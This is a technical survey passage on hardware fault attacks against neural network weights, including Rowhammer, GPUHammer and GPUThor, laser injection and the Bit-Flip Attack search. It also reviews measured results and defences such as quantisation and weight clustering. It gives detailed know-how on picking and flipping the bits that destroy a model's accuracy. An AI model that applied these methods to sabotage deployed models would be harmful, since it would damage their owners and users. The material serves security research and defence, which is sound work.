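Here h is the list of values that reach the layer, wₖ holds the weights for class k, and bₖ is the bias for that class. Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "ship". If the attacker raises the bias for "dog" by more than 2, the network classifies the picture as "dog". The attacker can work out the required change from the scores alone.

But increasing the bias adds the same amount to the "dog" score of every picture. Any other picture whose "dog" score was below the top score by less than that amount will also be labeled "dog", and a very large increase will give every picture that label.

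Liu and colleagues also attacked biases in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the last layer. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, note that this works only in networks with ReLU units and requires a very large change to the bias. Older units such as tanh level off at a maximum output. A ReLU's output has no maximum, so a large enough bias can outweigh all the other inputs to the later layers.

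In *Fault Sneaking Attack*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how much an attacker can do by changing only biases. Changing the biases in the last layer of a digit classifier could give one or two chosen images the wrong labels the attacker wanted, but it always failed with four or eight images. One reason is that changing a last-layer bias shifts a class's score by the same amount for every image. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 5 in one picture and by 3 in another, and the attacker wants to change only the first picture's label to "dog". "Dog" must gain more than 5 on "cat", which also puts "dog" ahead in the second picture.

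The gradient descent attack changes weights, whose effect varies from image to image. It uses the gradient of a chosen label's probability with respect to the parameters, and *SNIFF* (2020) likens it to FGSM with the parameters in place of the input. Following the gradient makes small changes to a great many parameters, and an attacker who relies on hardware faults has to cause another fault for each weight changed.

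Liu and colleagues therefore searched one layer at a time and compressed the result. Zhao and colleagues describe the compression as repeatedly setting the smallest change to zero and checking whether the image still gets the wrong label. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) credits these two techniques with making the attack more efficient and harder to notice.

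Liu and colleagues' 2017 method was fairly noticeable. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, using it to change the label of one image lowered overall accuracy by at least 3.86 percentage points on MNIST and 2.35 on CIFAR-10, compared with about one point for Zhao and colleagues' own method. The 2017 method also needed many faults. Dumont and colleagues put the number of altered weights at around a thousand, and at hundreds for a typical network on CIFAR-10 even after compression. Liu and colleagues mentioned lasers and Rowhammer as possible ways to make the changes, but only simulated the attacks.

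*On the Modular Redundancy of Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a later talk by members of the same group, classed adversarial examples as fault injection on the inputs and the single bias attack as fault injection on the model. The comparison fits the mathematics well but leaves out how memory faults work. Both 2017 attacks set parameters to values that the attacker has calculated. A memory fault flips a bit, and it might take a dozen flips to give a 32-bit weight one particular new value. Hong and colleagues instead asked how much harm a single flip can do.

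### What one flip does to a weight

The eight exponent bits count as 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so flipping the top one in 0.15625 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. The other bits do far less:

| Bit flipped | Change | New value of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.15625 |
| Exponent, 128 | 0 to 1 | about 5 × 10³⁷ |
| Exponent, 64 | 1 to 0 | about 0.000000000000000000008 |
| Exponent, 32 | 1 to 0 | about 0.00000000004 |
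| Exponent, 16 | 1 to 0 | about 0.000002 |
| Exponent, 8 | 1 to 0 | about 0.0006 |
| Exponent, 4 | 1 to 0 | about 0.01 |
| Exponent, 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.625 |
| Exponent, 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.3125 |
| First fraction bit | 0 to 1 | 0.21875 |

Most of these flips shrink the weight or change it by a small factor. Networks generally tolerate such changes, which is why engineers can routinely prune large numbers of weights with little loss of accuracy. Only flipping the top exponent bit can produce a value large enough to overwhelm all the others.

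This weight is typical, because trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, and the top exponent bit of any number with magnitude below 2 is 0. Flipping that bit would therefore make nearly any weight in a model enormous. The next three exponent bits are all 1 for magnitudes between about 0.00003 and 2, so flipping any of them only moves the weight towards zero.

Hong and colleagues confirmed the pattern by counting the harmful flips in five models. They found more than 1.5 million, all of which changed a 0 to a 1.

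The direction of a flip matters because some faults can change bits in only one direction. Dumont and colleagues aimed a laser at the flash memory of a 32-bit microcontroller, the kind of chip that runs small models in household and industrial devices. They could repeatably turn a chosen 0 into a 1 as the chip read it, but they could not turn a 1 into a 0. The stored data stayed intact, so inspecting the memory afterwards would not have revealed the fault. Flips from 0 to 1 are the harmful ones, though they did not run a neural network on the chip.

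### Nineteen models

Before 2019, researchers generally thought neural networks tolerated damaged weights well. Hong and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 model that lost no more than 5% of its accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. They point out that such results apply to accidental errors, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case.

To measure the worst case, they flipped bits one at a time and recorded the relative accuracy drop:

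(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A parameter counted as vulnerable if it had at least one bit whose flip lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10%. The drop is relative, so a model that starts at 95.7% has to fall below about 86.1%.

They flipped every bit of every parameter in eight small MNIST models. Larger models would have taken too long: they estimated 942 days for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For the six CIFAR-10 models, they tried only the exponent bits and checked accuracy on a tenth of the test images. For the five ImageNet models, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes, they drew 20,000 parameters at random, flipped only the top exponent bit of each, and repeated the draw five times. Some of the results were:

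| Model | Images | Parameters | Bits tried | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small baseline network | MNIST | 21,840 | all | 50.2% |
| Same network with PReLU units | MNIST | 21,843 | all | 99.2% |
| LeNet5 | MNIST | 61,706 | all | 46.8% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 million | exponent | 47.3% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 138 million | top exponent bit, sampled | 42.1% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 25.6 million | top exponent bit, sampled | 47.8% |
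| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 27.2 million | top exponent bit, sampled | 40.8% |

Every model except the PReLU network fell between about 40% and 51%. The ImageNet figures are conservative because a parameter might also have some other harmful bit. Most models had at least one parameter where flipping one bit removed over 90% of the accuracy, which in a ten-class task leaves the model no better than guessing.

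The share is close to half because a ReLU passes positive values to the next layer and replaces negative ones with zero. An enormous weight usually produces a value of the same sign, so the ReLU usually removes the effect of an enormous negative weight. About half of a network's weights are negative, and corrupting those is mostly harmless. With PReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of removing them, nearly every parameter became vulnerable. Even in a ReLU network, enormous negative weights in the first and last layers can do damage. The last layer feeds into softmax, the function that turns the final scores into probabilities, which does not cut off negative values. Hong and colleagues suspect that damage in the first layer acts much like damage to the image itself.

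Little else about a model's design affected the share of vulnerable parameters. Doubling a network's width left the share about the same, so the number of vulnerable parameters grew with the network. In VGG16, the vulnerable 42.1% comes to about 58 million parameters. Dropout and batch normalisation, two common training techniques that tend to keep weights small, lowered the share by at most 6.3 percentage points, since a smaller weight still has a 0 in its top exponent bit. InceptionV3 had a lower share mainly because it contains extra classifiers used only in training. Without them, its share was 46.5%.

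### Choosing the bit and hitting one by chance

These shares determine an attacker's chances. A surgical attacker, who can choose where the flip lands, can target the top exponent bit of a weight even without knowing the model, and would succeed about 42.1% of the time in VGG16. A blind attacker's flip is equally likely to hit any of a weight's 32 bits, so Hong and colleagues divide by 32 and estimate a 1.32% chance per flip. This is a lower bound because it counts only top exponent bits. At that rate, about 50 random flips inside the model give an even chance of serious damage.

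They then simulated both attackers with a database of the flips that Rowhammer had caused in 12 memory setups. The most susceptible setup had 21,538 recorded flips from 0 to 1, and the least susceptible had 1,365. The surgical attacker found a usable flip in every setup for all five ImageNet models, in a few seconds at best and minutes at worst.

The blind attacker made 25 attempts on VGG16 in each setup. On average, 15.6 of the 25 lowered accuracy by more than a tenth, with a range from 1 in the least susceptible setup to 24 in the most susceptible. The one success in the least susceptible setup came from a single bit flip, which removed 99.9% of the model's accuracy. Only 6 of the 300 attempts crashed the program, so a crash would seldom alert the owner to an attack.

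The simulation favours the blind attacker in one respect by letting flips land only in the memory of the program running the model. On a real machine, flips might also land elsewhere and crash the system. Hong and colleagues first performed the steps on physical machines, but decided that results from their own memory chips would be hard to generalise.

A surgical attacker without a copy of a private model may still be able to find its vulnerable parameters by studying the public model it was built from. Companies often build a model by taking a public one, freezing some of its layers and training the rest for a new task. Hong and colleagues did this with VGG16 and ResNet50, freezing the first ten layers and retraining the rest to recognize traffic signs and flowers. Every vulnerable parameter they found in the frozen layers of the public model was also vulnerable in the new one, and so were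 more than half of those in the retrained layers.

### Bounded activations and low-precision weights

A flipped bit does damage by sending one enormous value through the later layers, so capping each unit's output should limit the damage. Hong and colleagues replaced the ordinary ReLU in several models with ReLU6, which caps its output at 6, both with and without retraining. They also tried setting each layer's cap to the largest value that occurs there on normal images.

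| Model | Units | Accuracy without an attack | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | ReLU | 98.1% | 50.2% |
| Small MNIST network, retrained | ReLU6 | 98.2% | 1.4% |
| AlexNet | ReLU | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet, not retrained | ReLU6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet, not retrained | fitted limit | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16, not retrained | ReLU6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
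| VGG16, not retrained | fitted limit | 64.3% | 12.1% |

Replacing ReLU with ReLU6 reduced the vulnerable share of AlexNet's parameters from 47% to 3%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by nearly 17 percentage points. This is probably because a network trained without a limit often produces values above 6 in normal use, and ReLU6 cuts these off too. The fitted limit is a better guide to what an owner could gain without retraining, since it left accuracy unchanged and reduced the vulnerable share to 5% in AlexNet and 12% in VGG16. In VGG16 that still leaves about 17 million vulnerable parameters, and a surgical attacker needs only one, so a limit of this kind helps mainly against blind attackers. It also doesn't protect the last layer, which has no ReLU to replace.

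The other defence was to store the weights in a format that has no exponent. Hong and colleagues converted LeNet5 to 8-bit quantised weights, where one flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps. The share of vulnerable parameters fell from 49.0% to zero, and accuracy from 99.24% to 99.03%. In a version with nearly all weights reduced to −1 or 1, the share was 1.0%, and most of the vulnerable parameters were in the first and last layers.

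This is a much better result than the activation limits gave, but it comes from one small network that classifies digits, and it concerns one flip at a time. An attacker can still look for several flips that do serious damage together, which is why Rakin and colleagues needed a search. A quantised model also keeps numbers other than weights in memory. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei look for single points of failure in the rest of the implementation. A layer's step size is an obvious candidate, since it is usually a floating-point number and multiplies every weight in the layer.

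### Faults in graphics memory

*GPUHammer* moved the attack from simulated main memory to a real graphics card. Researchers at the University of Toronto tested an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker shares the card with the victim and has ordinary user privileges. With error correction off, the researchers caused eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tested, out of at least 192 on the card.

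Eight flips were enough because some could fall on the top exponent bit of a weight. The models in the test used 16-bit floating-point weights, which have five exponent bits instead of the eight in 32-bit weights. Flipping the top one multiplies a weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.15625 becomes 10,240. That is tiny compared with the 32-bit result but still far larger than any normal weight.

The researchers attacked the same five ImageNet architectures that Hong and colleagues had used. A single flip lowered accuracy by between 56% and 80%. In the worst case, accuracy fell from around 80% to under 1%, according to Particle.news' *GPUHammer Attack Prompts Nvidia to Mandate ECC on GDDR6 AI GPUs*. The 56% drop may also have been an almost total loss of accuracy, since AlexNet started at only 56.5% in Hong and colleagues' tests.

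The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA in January 2025, and then to the large cloud companies. NVIDIA responded by recommending that owners turn on error correction (ECC). Particle.news reports that ECC reduces speed by roughly 10% and usable memory by roughly 6%, which helps to explain why some users leave it off. Amazon's and Google's cloud services let customers disable it.

Two further attacks, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach, followed in April 2026 and went beyond damaging a model. devtake's *GPUHammer grew up* reports that three teams extended the original work that year, with attacks that could take full control of the machine. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* also describes GPUBreach as a way to take over the whole system, including any AI models on the card. An attacker with that control no longer depends on where a flip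 lands and can overwrite any number of weights with any values.

ECC stopped GPUHammer and, later, GPUBreach. GPUThor, which the Toronto group published in August 2026, was the first attack to defeat ECC on NVIDIA cards.

### How error correction fails

The extra bits in error-correcting memory make any two valid patterns differ in several places. The simplest example with the same properties as the memory on these cards stores each bit as four copies. The only valid patterns are then 0000 and 1111, whose Hamming distance is 4. Suppose that the memory holds 0000:

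- After one flip it holds, say, 0001. This is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the memory restores 0000.
- After two flips it holds 0011, which is equally far from both. The memory detects the error but cannot repair it.
- After three flips it holds 0111. This is closer to 1111, so the memory "repairs" it to 1111, and nothing reports an error.

Real memory uses only a few extra bits to protect many, but it has the same weakness when several bits in the same protected group flip.

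The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that, with ECC off, GPUThor produced between 500 and 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks. With ECC on, the researchers recorded 387 double errors, which the memory detected but could not repair, and two triple errors, which it silently turned into wrong values.

The double errors are enough to deny others the use of a card. On an A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor forced a reset every two hours, which ended every job on the card, and within a day the card reported itself as defective. The triple errors are more worrying in principle because one could leave an undetected wrong weight in a model, but two such errors are too few for an attacker to rely on. The more serious threat to a model's weights is again a takeover of the machine, which GPUThor achieved on all four cards on which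 its developers confirmed the attack: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000.

It is less clear how far the problem extends beyond these workstation cards. NVIDIA found no flips on cards with two other types of memory, GDDR6X and HBM2e, and the researchers found none on HBM or GDDR7. But The Next Web repeats a report that a takeover could still be possible on the A100, a server card with the same class of error correction. NVIDIA had not confirmed or denied this when the article appeared.

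The researchers informed NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon on 29 April 2026, according to CyberInsider (2026), and kept their work private until NVIDIA published new guidance in August. In that guidance, NVIDIA advises owners to use ECC, isolate the card from the host's memory, monitor error reports and restrict untrusted programs. The researchers also advise against sharing a card between users who do not trust each other, and recommend treating a sudden rise in corrected errors as a sign of an attack.

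Root (2026) is more sceptical in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calling the attack partially effective and attacks of this type complex and largely theoretical. That seems fair as a judgement of how likely a criminal is to choose this method over an easier one. But the resets and takeovers happened on real cards with the recommended protection switched on, and software cannot fully fix the problem. According to the researchers, a complete solution needs graphics memory that can correct several errors at once or has the stronger Rowhammer defences designed for newer main memory. Owners of the affected cards would have to replace them to get either.

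## The Bit-Flip Attack, which applies the gradient-sign rule to stored weights

Hong and colleagues found no single bit flip that seriously damaged an 8-bit version of LeNet5. In the same year, Rakin and colleagues showed that 13 flips can reduce the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 to chance. Their Bit-Flip Attack (BFA) uses FGSM's rule for which way to change a value and adds a search for the few bits worth flipping.

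### Why the attack targets quantised weights

Rakin and colleagues considered floating-point weights so easy to attack that no algorithm was needed. In their test, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight made ResNet-18 fail on ImageNet. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that such a flip works slightly less than half the time, but an attacker whose first flip fails can try another.

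Quantised weights have a bounded range, so random bit flips do little damage. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, its accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Only one bit in eight is a top bit, and flipping it changes just one of the network's 11.7 million weights, by roughly the size of the largest weight in its layer. An attacker therefore has to find the weights where a change of limited size does unusual harm. Quantised models were also the more relevant target, because many deployed networks run on hardware built for 8-bit arithmetic, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units.

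### The sign rule for bits

Label the bits of a weight b₇ to b₀, from the top bit down, and call the layer's step size Δ. In two's complement the weight is

w = Δ × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀)

A bit can only be 0 or 1, but the formula also makes sense for values in between, so one can ask how fast the loss would change as a bit moved from one to the other. By the chain rule, the answer is the gradient for the weight, multiplied by the step size and by what the bit counts for:

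- ∂L/∂b₇ = −128Δ × ∂L/∂w
- ∂L/∂bᵢ = 2ⁱΔ × ∂L/∂w, for the other seven bits

FGSM would now add the sign of the gradient to each bit:

b̂ = b + sign(∂L/∂b)

Adding the sign of the gradient to a bit works when a 0 has a positive gradient and becomes 1, or when a 1 has a negative gradient and becomes 0. In the other two cases the result is −1 or 2, which a bit cannot hold. In an image attack, pixels that are already fully black or white can also leave the valid range, and clipping brings them back. Any bit can have this problem, because both of its possible values are at the edge of the range.

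Rakin and colleagues call this an overflow and replace the addition with a mask m:

m = b ⊕ (sign(∂L/∂b)/2 + 0.5)

b̂ = b ⊕ m

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are the same. The expression in brackets turns a positive sign into 1 and a negative sign into 0, which is the value the bit should have to increase the loss. The mask is 1 only where the current bit differs from that value.

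| Current bit | Sign of its gradient | Mask | New bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | − | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | + | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | − | 1 | 0 |

In every row the new bit equals the bracketed expression, so it can be computed without the mask. The mask shows which bits need a fault and which the attacker can leave alone.

### One weight, bit by bit

Suppose a layer has a step size of 0.01 and stores one of its weights as the integer 5, or 00000101 in binary, so the weight is 0.05. If the gradient of the loss with respect to this weight is −0.2, lowering the weight raises the loss.

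| Bit counts as | Current bit | Gradient | Loss-raising value | Predicted rise from a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | 0 | 0.256 | 1 | 0.256 |
| 64 | 0 | −0.128 | 0 | bit stays |
| 32 | 0 | −0.064 | 0 | bit stays |
| 16 | 0 | −0.032 | 0 | bit stays |
| 8 | 0 | −0.016 | 0 | bit stays |
| 4 | 1 | −0.008 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.004 | 0 | bit stays |
| 1 | 1 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |

Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −123, so the weight goes from 0.05 to −1.23. The change is −1.28, and multiplying it by the gradient of −0.2 gives the predicted rise in loss of 0.256. The next bit down is already 0, the value that gives the higher predicted loss. Changing it to 1 would increase the weight by 0.64 and lower the predicted loss by 0.128.

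Applying the rule to all eight bits would flip three of them and give 10000000, or −128, the lowest value the format allows. With a positive gradient, the result would be 127, the highest. A literal FGSM step on the bits would push every weight to one end of its range. Even if about half of the bits already had the right value, this would take some 47 million flips in ResNet-18, far too many for an attacker who has to cause each one with a hardware fault.

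The predicted rise is also unreliable, because a change of 1.28 is large. In the toy model used earlier to introduce gradients, lowering the first weight by 1.28 raises the loss by 0.83, not the 0.64 predicted from the gradient. The error can be much larger in a deep network and can go in either direction. For both reasons, BFA uses the gradient only to shortlist flips, and then tries them out.

### Progressive bit search

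Each round of the search adds one flip:

1. Run the sample images through the network and back, to find the gradient for every bit.
2. In each layer, take the bit with the largest absolute gradient, flip it, measure the loss, and restore the bit.
3. Compare the layers, and make the flip permanent in the one where the loss was highest.

The attacker repeats this with fresh gradients until accuracy has fallen far enough or the allowed flips run out. Suppose the best bits in three layers have predicted loss increases of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, but the trial flips raise the loss by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The search keeps the flip in the first layer, although the predicted increase was larger in the second. For a network with 20 layers, a round takes one backward pass and 20 trial runs. Trying every bit of ResNet-18 separately would take more than 93 million trial runs.

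The published equations rank the bits before they apply the mask, so a bit that already has its loss-raising value can rank first but not be flipped. A working search has to skip such bits. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (Levy, Benedek and Sharif, 2024) makes this an explicit step in its version for floating-point weights.

*A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) describes the flipping rule as a variant of FGSM. The attack as a whole is closer to PGD, because it recomputes the gradient after each change. A single change may alter the gradient throughout the network.

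Levy and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by flipping 70 bits in floating-point networks that classify handwritten digits and varying the number of rounds. They allowed only flips that kept the weights within their original range. In a large VGG network, 70 flips in a single round lowered accuracy by 8% of its starting value, while ten rounds of seven flips lowered it by 84%. In a small network, the figures were 69% and 89%. Fourteen rounds of five did no better than ten rounds of seven, so the benefit levels off.

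Even with many rounds, the search is greedy because it normally judges one flip at a time, so it can miss a pair of flips that have little effect separately but a large effect together. Later researchers have mostly kept the method and changed how it shortlists candidates. *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning* (2026) uses gradients to select promising weights, then applies each candidate flip and measures the fall in accuracy directly.

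### What the attacker measures

The loss in this search measures disagreement with the clean model's outputs on 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet. The targets are presumably the model's predicted classes rather than its full probabilities. If the targets were the probabilities, the usual cross-entropy loss would start at its minimum and every gradient would be zero, so the search could not use gradients to rank bits.

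An attacker who has the weights needs only a small sample of images, or none. Rakin and colleagues could attack ResNet-18 with 16 images, and larger samples were not consistently better. They got the best results with 128 images, but 32 worked better than 256. In *BDFA*, Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021) used only artificial images, generated to match the statistics that a network's batch-normalisation layers keep from training. Four bit flips chosen with these images lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.96% to 13.94%.

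### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Rakin and colleagues counted the bit flips needed to bring ImageNet accuracy below 0.2%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes gives 0.1%. They ran each attack five times, with different sample images, and reported the median. All four networks had 8-bit weights.

| Network | Accuracy before | Bits that store the weights | Median flips | Share of bits flipped |
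|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.13% | 488,806,720 | 17 | 1 in 29 million |
| ResNet-18 | 69.50% | 93,516,096 | 13 | 1 in 7 million |
| ResNet-34 | 73.13% | 174,381,376 | 11 | 1 in 16 million |
| ResNet-50 | 75.84% | 204,456,256 | 11 | 1 in 19 million |

The shares in the last column come from dividing the other two figures. Rakin and colleagues put the share for ResNet-50 at roughly 0.000003%, and in their preprint they also give 0.00003%. Eleven bits out of 204,456,256 is about 0.0000054%.

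They point out that the larger ResNets needed fewer flips. A difference between 13 and 11 flips over five runs is too small to establish a trend, and the median tended to rise with depth in their CIFAR-10 tests. In those tests, they attacked four ResNets with 8-, 6- and 4-bit weights until accuracy fell below 11%. The table gives the median of five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Network | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
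|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 (7–17) | 11 (8–13) | 7 (7–12) |
| ResNet-32 | 12 (8–31) | 12 (9–23) | 14 (10–17) |
| ResNet-44 | 11 (6–22) | 15 (13–17) | 15 (14–50) |
| ResNet-56 | 18 (16–22) | 17 (16–21) | 21 (9–24) |

The attack needed fewer than 20 flips in 48 of the 60 runs. The lowest and highest counts, 6 and 50, both came from ResNet-44. Using fewer bits per weight gave no consistent protection. In one run on ResNet-56, the search flipped a bit and later flipped it back, so 23 flips left the weights at a Hamming distance of 21 from the original.

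### Accuracy stops at chance

A strong attack on inputs can bring accuracy close to zero because the attacker fits a separate perturbation to each image. BFA uses one set of altered weights for every image, and it cannot bring accuracy on CIFAR-10 far below 10%. Once the network's output hardly depends on the image, its accuracy is about the same as random guessing. For example, a network that labels every image "ship" is still correct on the tenth of the test images that show ships. To score much lower, the network would have to keep distinguishing the classes and reliably mislabel them.

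The last part of this fall in accuracy has distorted how researchers measure the attack. Hector and colleagues trained five copies of two networks from different random starting points, attacked each copy five times, and recorded how many bit flips it took to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to several levels. The table shows averages over all the copies, with the lowest and highest average for a single copy in brackets.

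| Accuracy falls below | Flips for ResNet-20 | Flips for VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8 (1.6–3.6) | 3.4 (3.0–4.0) |
| 50% | 5.0 (2.4–6.6) | 7.6 (6.6–9.0) |
| 25% | 8.5 (3.6–12.4) | 15.4 (13.2–19.6) |
| 11% | 19.0 (7.0–27.4) | 73.0 (42.6–113.2) |

The attack used nearly four-fifths of its flips on VGG-11 to lower accuracy from 25% to 11%, when the network was already useless. Most of the variation in the number of flips also arose in this range. For one copy of VGG-11, the standard deviation over five attacks was 52 flips at 11% accuracy and less than 4 at 25%. VGG-11 needed almost four times as many flips as ResNet-20 to reach 11%, but about the same number to reach 75%. Hector and colleagues recommend limiting the attacker to a fixed number of flips, as researchers do with ε for images, or at least reporting results at several accuracy levels.

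### Early layers and the linear explanation

Rakin and colleagues explain why a few flips can do so much damage by citing Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks are too linear. On this view, an error that enters at an early layer grows as later layers multiply it. They tested this on VGG16 with CIFAR-10 images. Twenty flips confined to the first convolutional layer lowered accuracy to 10.06%, compared with 84.61% for 20 flips confined to the last layer. When the search could choose any layer, it needed 15 flips, 9 of which were in the first six layers.

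They write that the linear theory may be too simple and may not hold for every architecture. In ResNets, which have skip connections that carry values past some layers, the flips were spread fairly evenly through the network.

Hector and colleagues measured the damage from each flip as well as its position, which partly resolves this. In ResNet-20, the first layer and the first of the three blocks that follow it received about half of the flips but caused 73% of the lost accuracy. The last block received 22% of the flips and caused under 6% of the loss. In VGG-11, the first layer alone caused 51% of the damage. Flips in early layers therefore do the most damage in both kinds of network, even where the search spreads flips across layers.

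But a simpler reason to expect this is that a convolutional layer reuses each weight at every position in the image. In a 32 by 32 image, one wrong weight in the first layer of VGG16 disturbs about a thousand values, while one wrong weight in the last layer disturbs the score of a single class. The first layer could easily be more sensitive even if errors did not grow at all.

Fully connected networks do not reuse weights in this way. Hector and colleagues attacked a four-layer network of this kind that classifies handwritten digits, and the search never chose a bit in the first layer. Every flip landed in the last layer when the network was trained with one learning rate, and more than half landed in the second layer with another. Changing the learning rate also made a difference of about 45 in the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to chance.

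They then added a convolutional layer at the front of this network. BFA still concentrated on the last layer, where the gradients were largest, and the modified network appeared about as robust as the original. But when they restricted the attack to the new first layer, it needed over 50 fewer flips to reduce accuracy to 20%. The greedy search had missed this much better attack because the gradients in the first layer became large only after the attack had flipped some bits elsewhere. Testing with the standard attack would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness, much as testing with FGSM once did for networks that PGD could break.

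The standard attack does even worse on graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules, where the connections between items carry the information. Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, tried it on quantised networks that have to tell differently connected graphs apart. In some cases it hardly did better than random flips, even after 2,000 of them. They cite estimates that a real attacker could make at most 24 to 50 precise flips in several hours, so 2,000 would be impractical. Their own attack succeeds by flipping a small fraction of the bits. It targets the part of the network that gives different graphs different internal values, instead of simply seeking the greatest rise in the ordinary loss. Resistance to BFA is therefore weak evidence of resistance to bit flips in general.

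### The search on real hardware

Rakin and colleagues only simulated their bit flips. A year later, in *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) used Rowhammer to carry out a version of the attack on real computers. Their search considers only bits that Rowhammer can flip in the machine's memory. They attacked 11 architectures trained on four datasets and reduced the networks' accuracy to the level of random guessing within a few minutes. Having fewer bits to choose from therefore does not protect the model.

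Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, returned to the 32-bit microcontroller and attacked a neural network running on it. As before, the laser could only turn 0s into 1s. In two's complement, changing the top bit from 0 to 1 always subtracts 128 steps, so the most powerful kind of fault can only lower a weight. In the example above, the weight of 0.05 would be open to attack because its gradient is negative. If its gradient were positive, the top bit would already have the value that raises the loss.

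Dumont and colleagues adapted BFA to these conditions. Their search still ranks the bits by gradient, but drops those that are already 1 and those that the laser cannot reach in the same run. The laser could reach only a quarter of the weights at a time. The network had only 620 parameters and an accuracy of 92% on handwritten digits. Accuracy fell to 39% with five faults and to 25% with ten, and further faults made no difference. Ten chosen faults did roughly as much damage as the worst laser position without the search, which set 25 bits and lowered accuracy by 65.5%.

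The simulated attack closely predicted the measured accuracy, which suggests that an evaluator can find a model's weak points in software before testing the chip. The experiment also shows that gradients can guide real faults. However, five faults are 0.1% of this network's bits, thousands of times the share that Rakin and colleagues needed on ImageNet, so the experiment gives little indication of how a large network would respond to a laser.

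BFA requires knowing the weights, and an attacker may be able to learn part of them by causing faults. If setting a bit to 1 changes the model's outputs, the bit must have been 0. Dumont and colleagues used this reasoning to recover 91.9% of the top bits in a simulation with a digit classifier of 109,000 parameters. *DeepSteal*, a 2022 paper that Rakin co-wrote, applied a related method to computer memory. According to its abstract, substitute models trained with the leaked bits reached over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and could be used to make adversarial images that fooled the original model.

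### Training on flipped bits

Rakin and colleagues found that training a network on flipped bits did not make it more robust, although training on adversarial images does protect a network to some extent. For each batch of images, they computed two losses, one for the ordinary network and one for the same network after BFA had flipped one bit, and trained the weights to reduce both. They attribute the failure to the number of possible flips, which is close to 93 million in ResNet-18, so some harmful ones will remain however many the network learns to withstand.

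This can't be the full explanation, because the number of possible changes to an image is also enormous, and adversarial training still helps there. The test was also limited, because it trained the network against one flip at a time, while the attack makes a dozen or more in sequence and chooses each based on the earlier ones. Networks trained against FGSM fail against PGD for a similar reason. The result is a good reason to doubt the simplest form of the defence, but it doesn't settle whether a stronger form could work.

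### Binary and clustered weights

The defences that have done best change the weights so that no flip can move one very far. In *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) trained networks with binary weights, each stored as a single bit. They also tried a milder version called piece-wise clustering, which *ZeBRA* (2021) explains as adding a penalty to the training loss that gathers a layer's positive weights around one value and its negative weights around another. BFA tends to pick weights near zero and make them large, and clustering leaves few weights there.

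Clustering may also help because, under quantisation, the largest weight in a layer determines how far a flip can move the others. If a typical weight is 0.1 and the largest is 1.27, flipping the top bit moves a weight by 1.28, or nearly 13 times the typical size. If clustering brings the largest weight down to 0.2, the flip moves a weight by only about 0.2, the same amount as when a binary weight changes from 0.1 to −0.1.

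He and colleagues report that an attacker needed 19.3 times as many flips to bring a defended ResNet-20 below 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as an undefended one, and 480.1 times as many for VGG-11. Even the weakest ResNet-20 in the tests above, which needed only seven flips, would then need about 135, well beyond the estimated 24 to 50 that an attacker can make in several hours.

The figure for VGG-11 needs more caution. Hector and colleagues found that the 2020 paper gives two different averages, 56.6 and 16.4, for the number of flips needed to break the same undefended network. Their own tests with the original code gave about 56. The model that He and colleagues released needs only about ten flips, but its weights are very unusual. Each layer has one weight with an absolute value close to 3, and the rest are near zero. The large weight sets the layer's step size, so flipping the top bit of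 any other weight changes that weight by about 3. If the factor of 480.1 is relative to the average of 16.4, it corresponds to about 7,900 flips, which is only about 140 times the higher average. The defence would still be strong, but much of its apparent advantage would come from a weak baseline.

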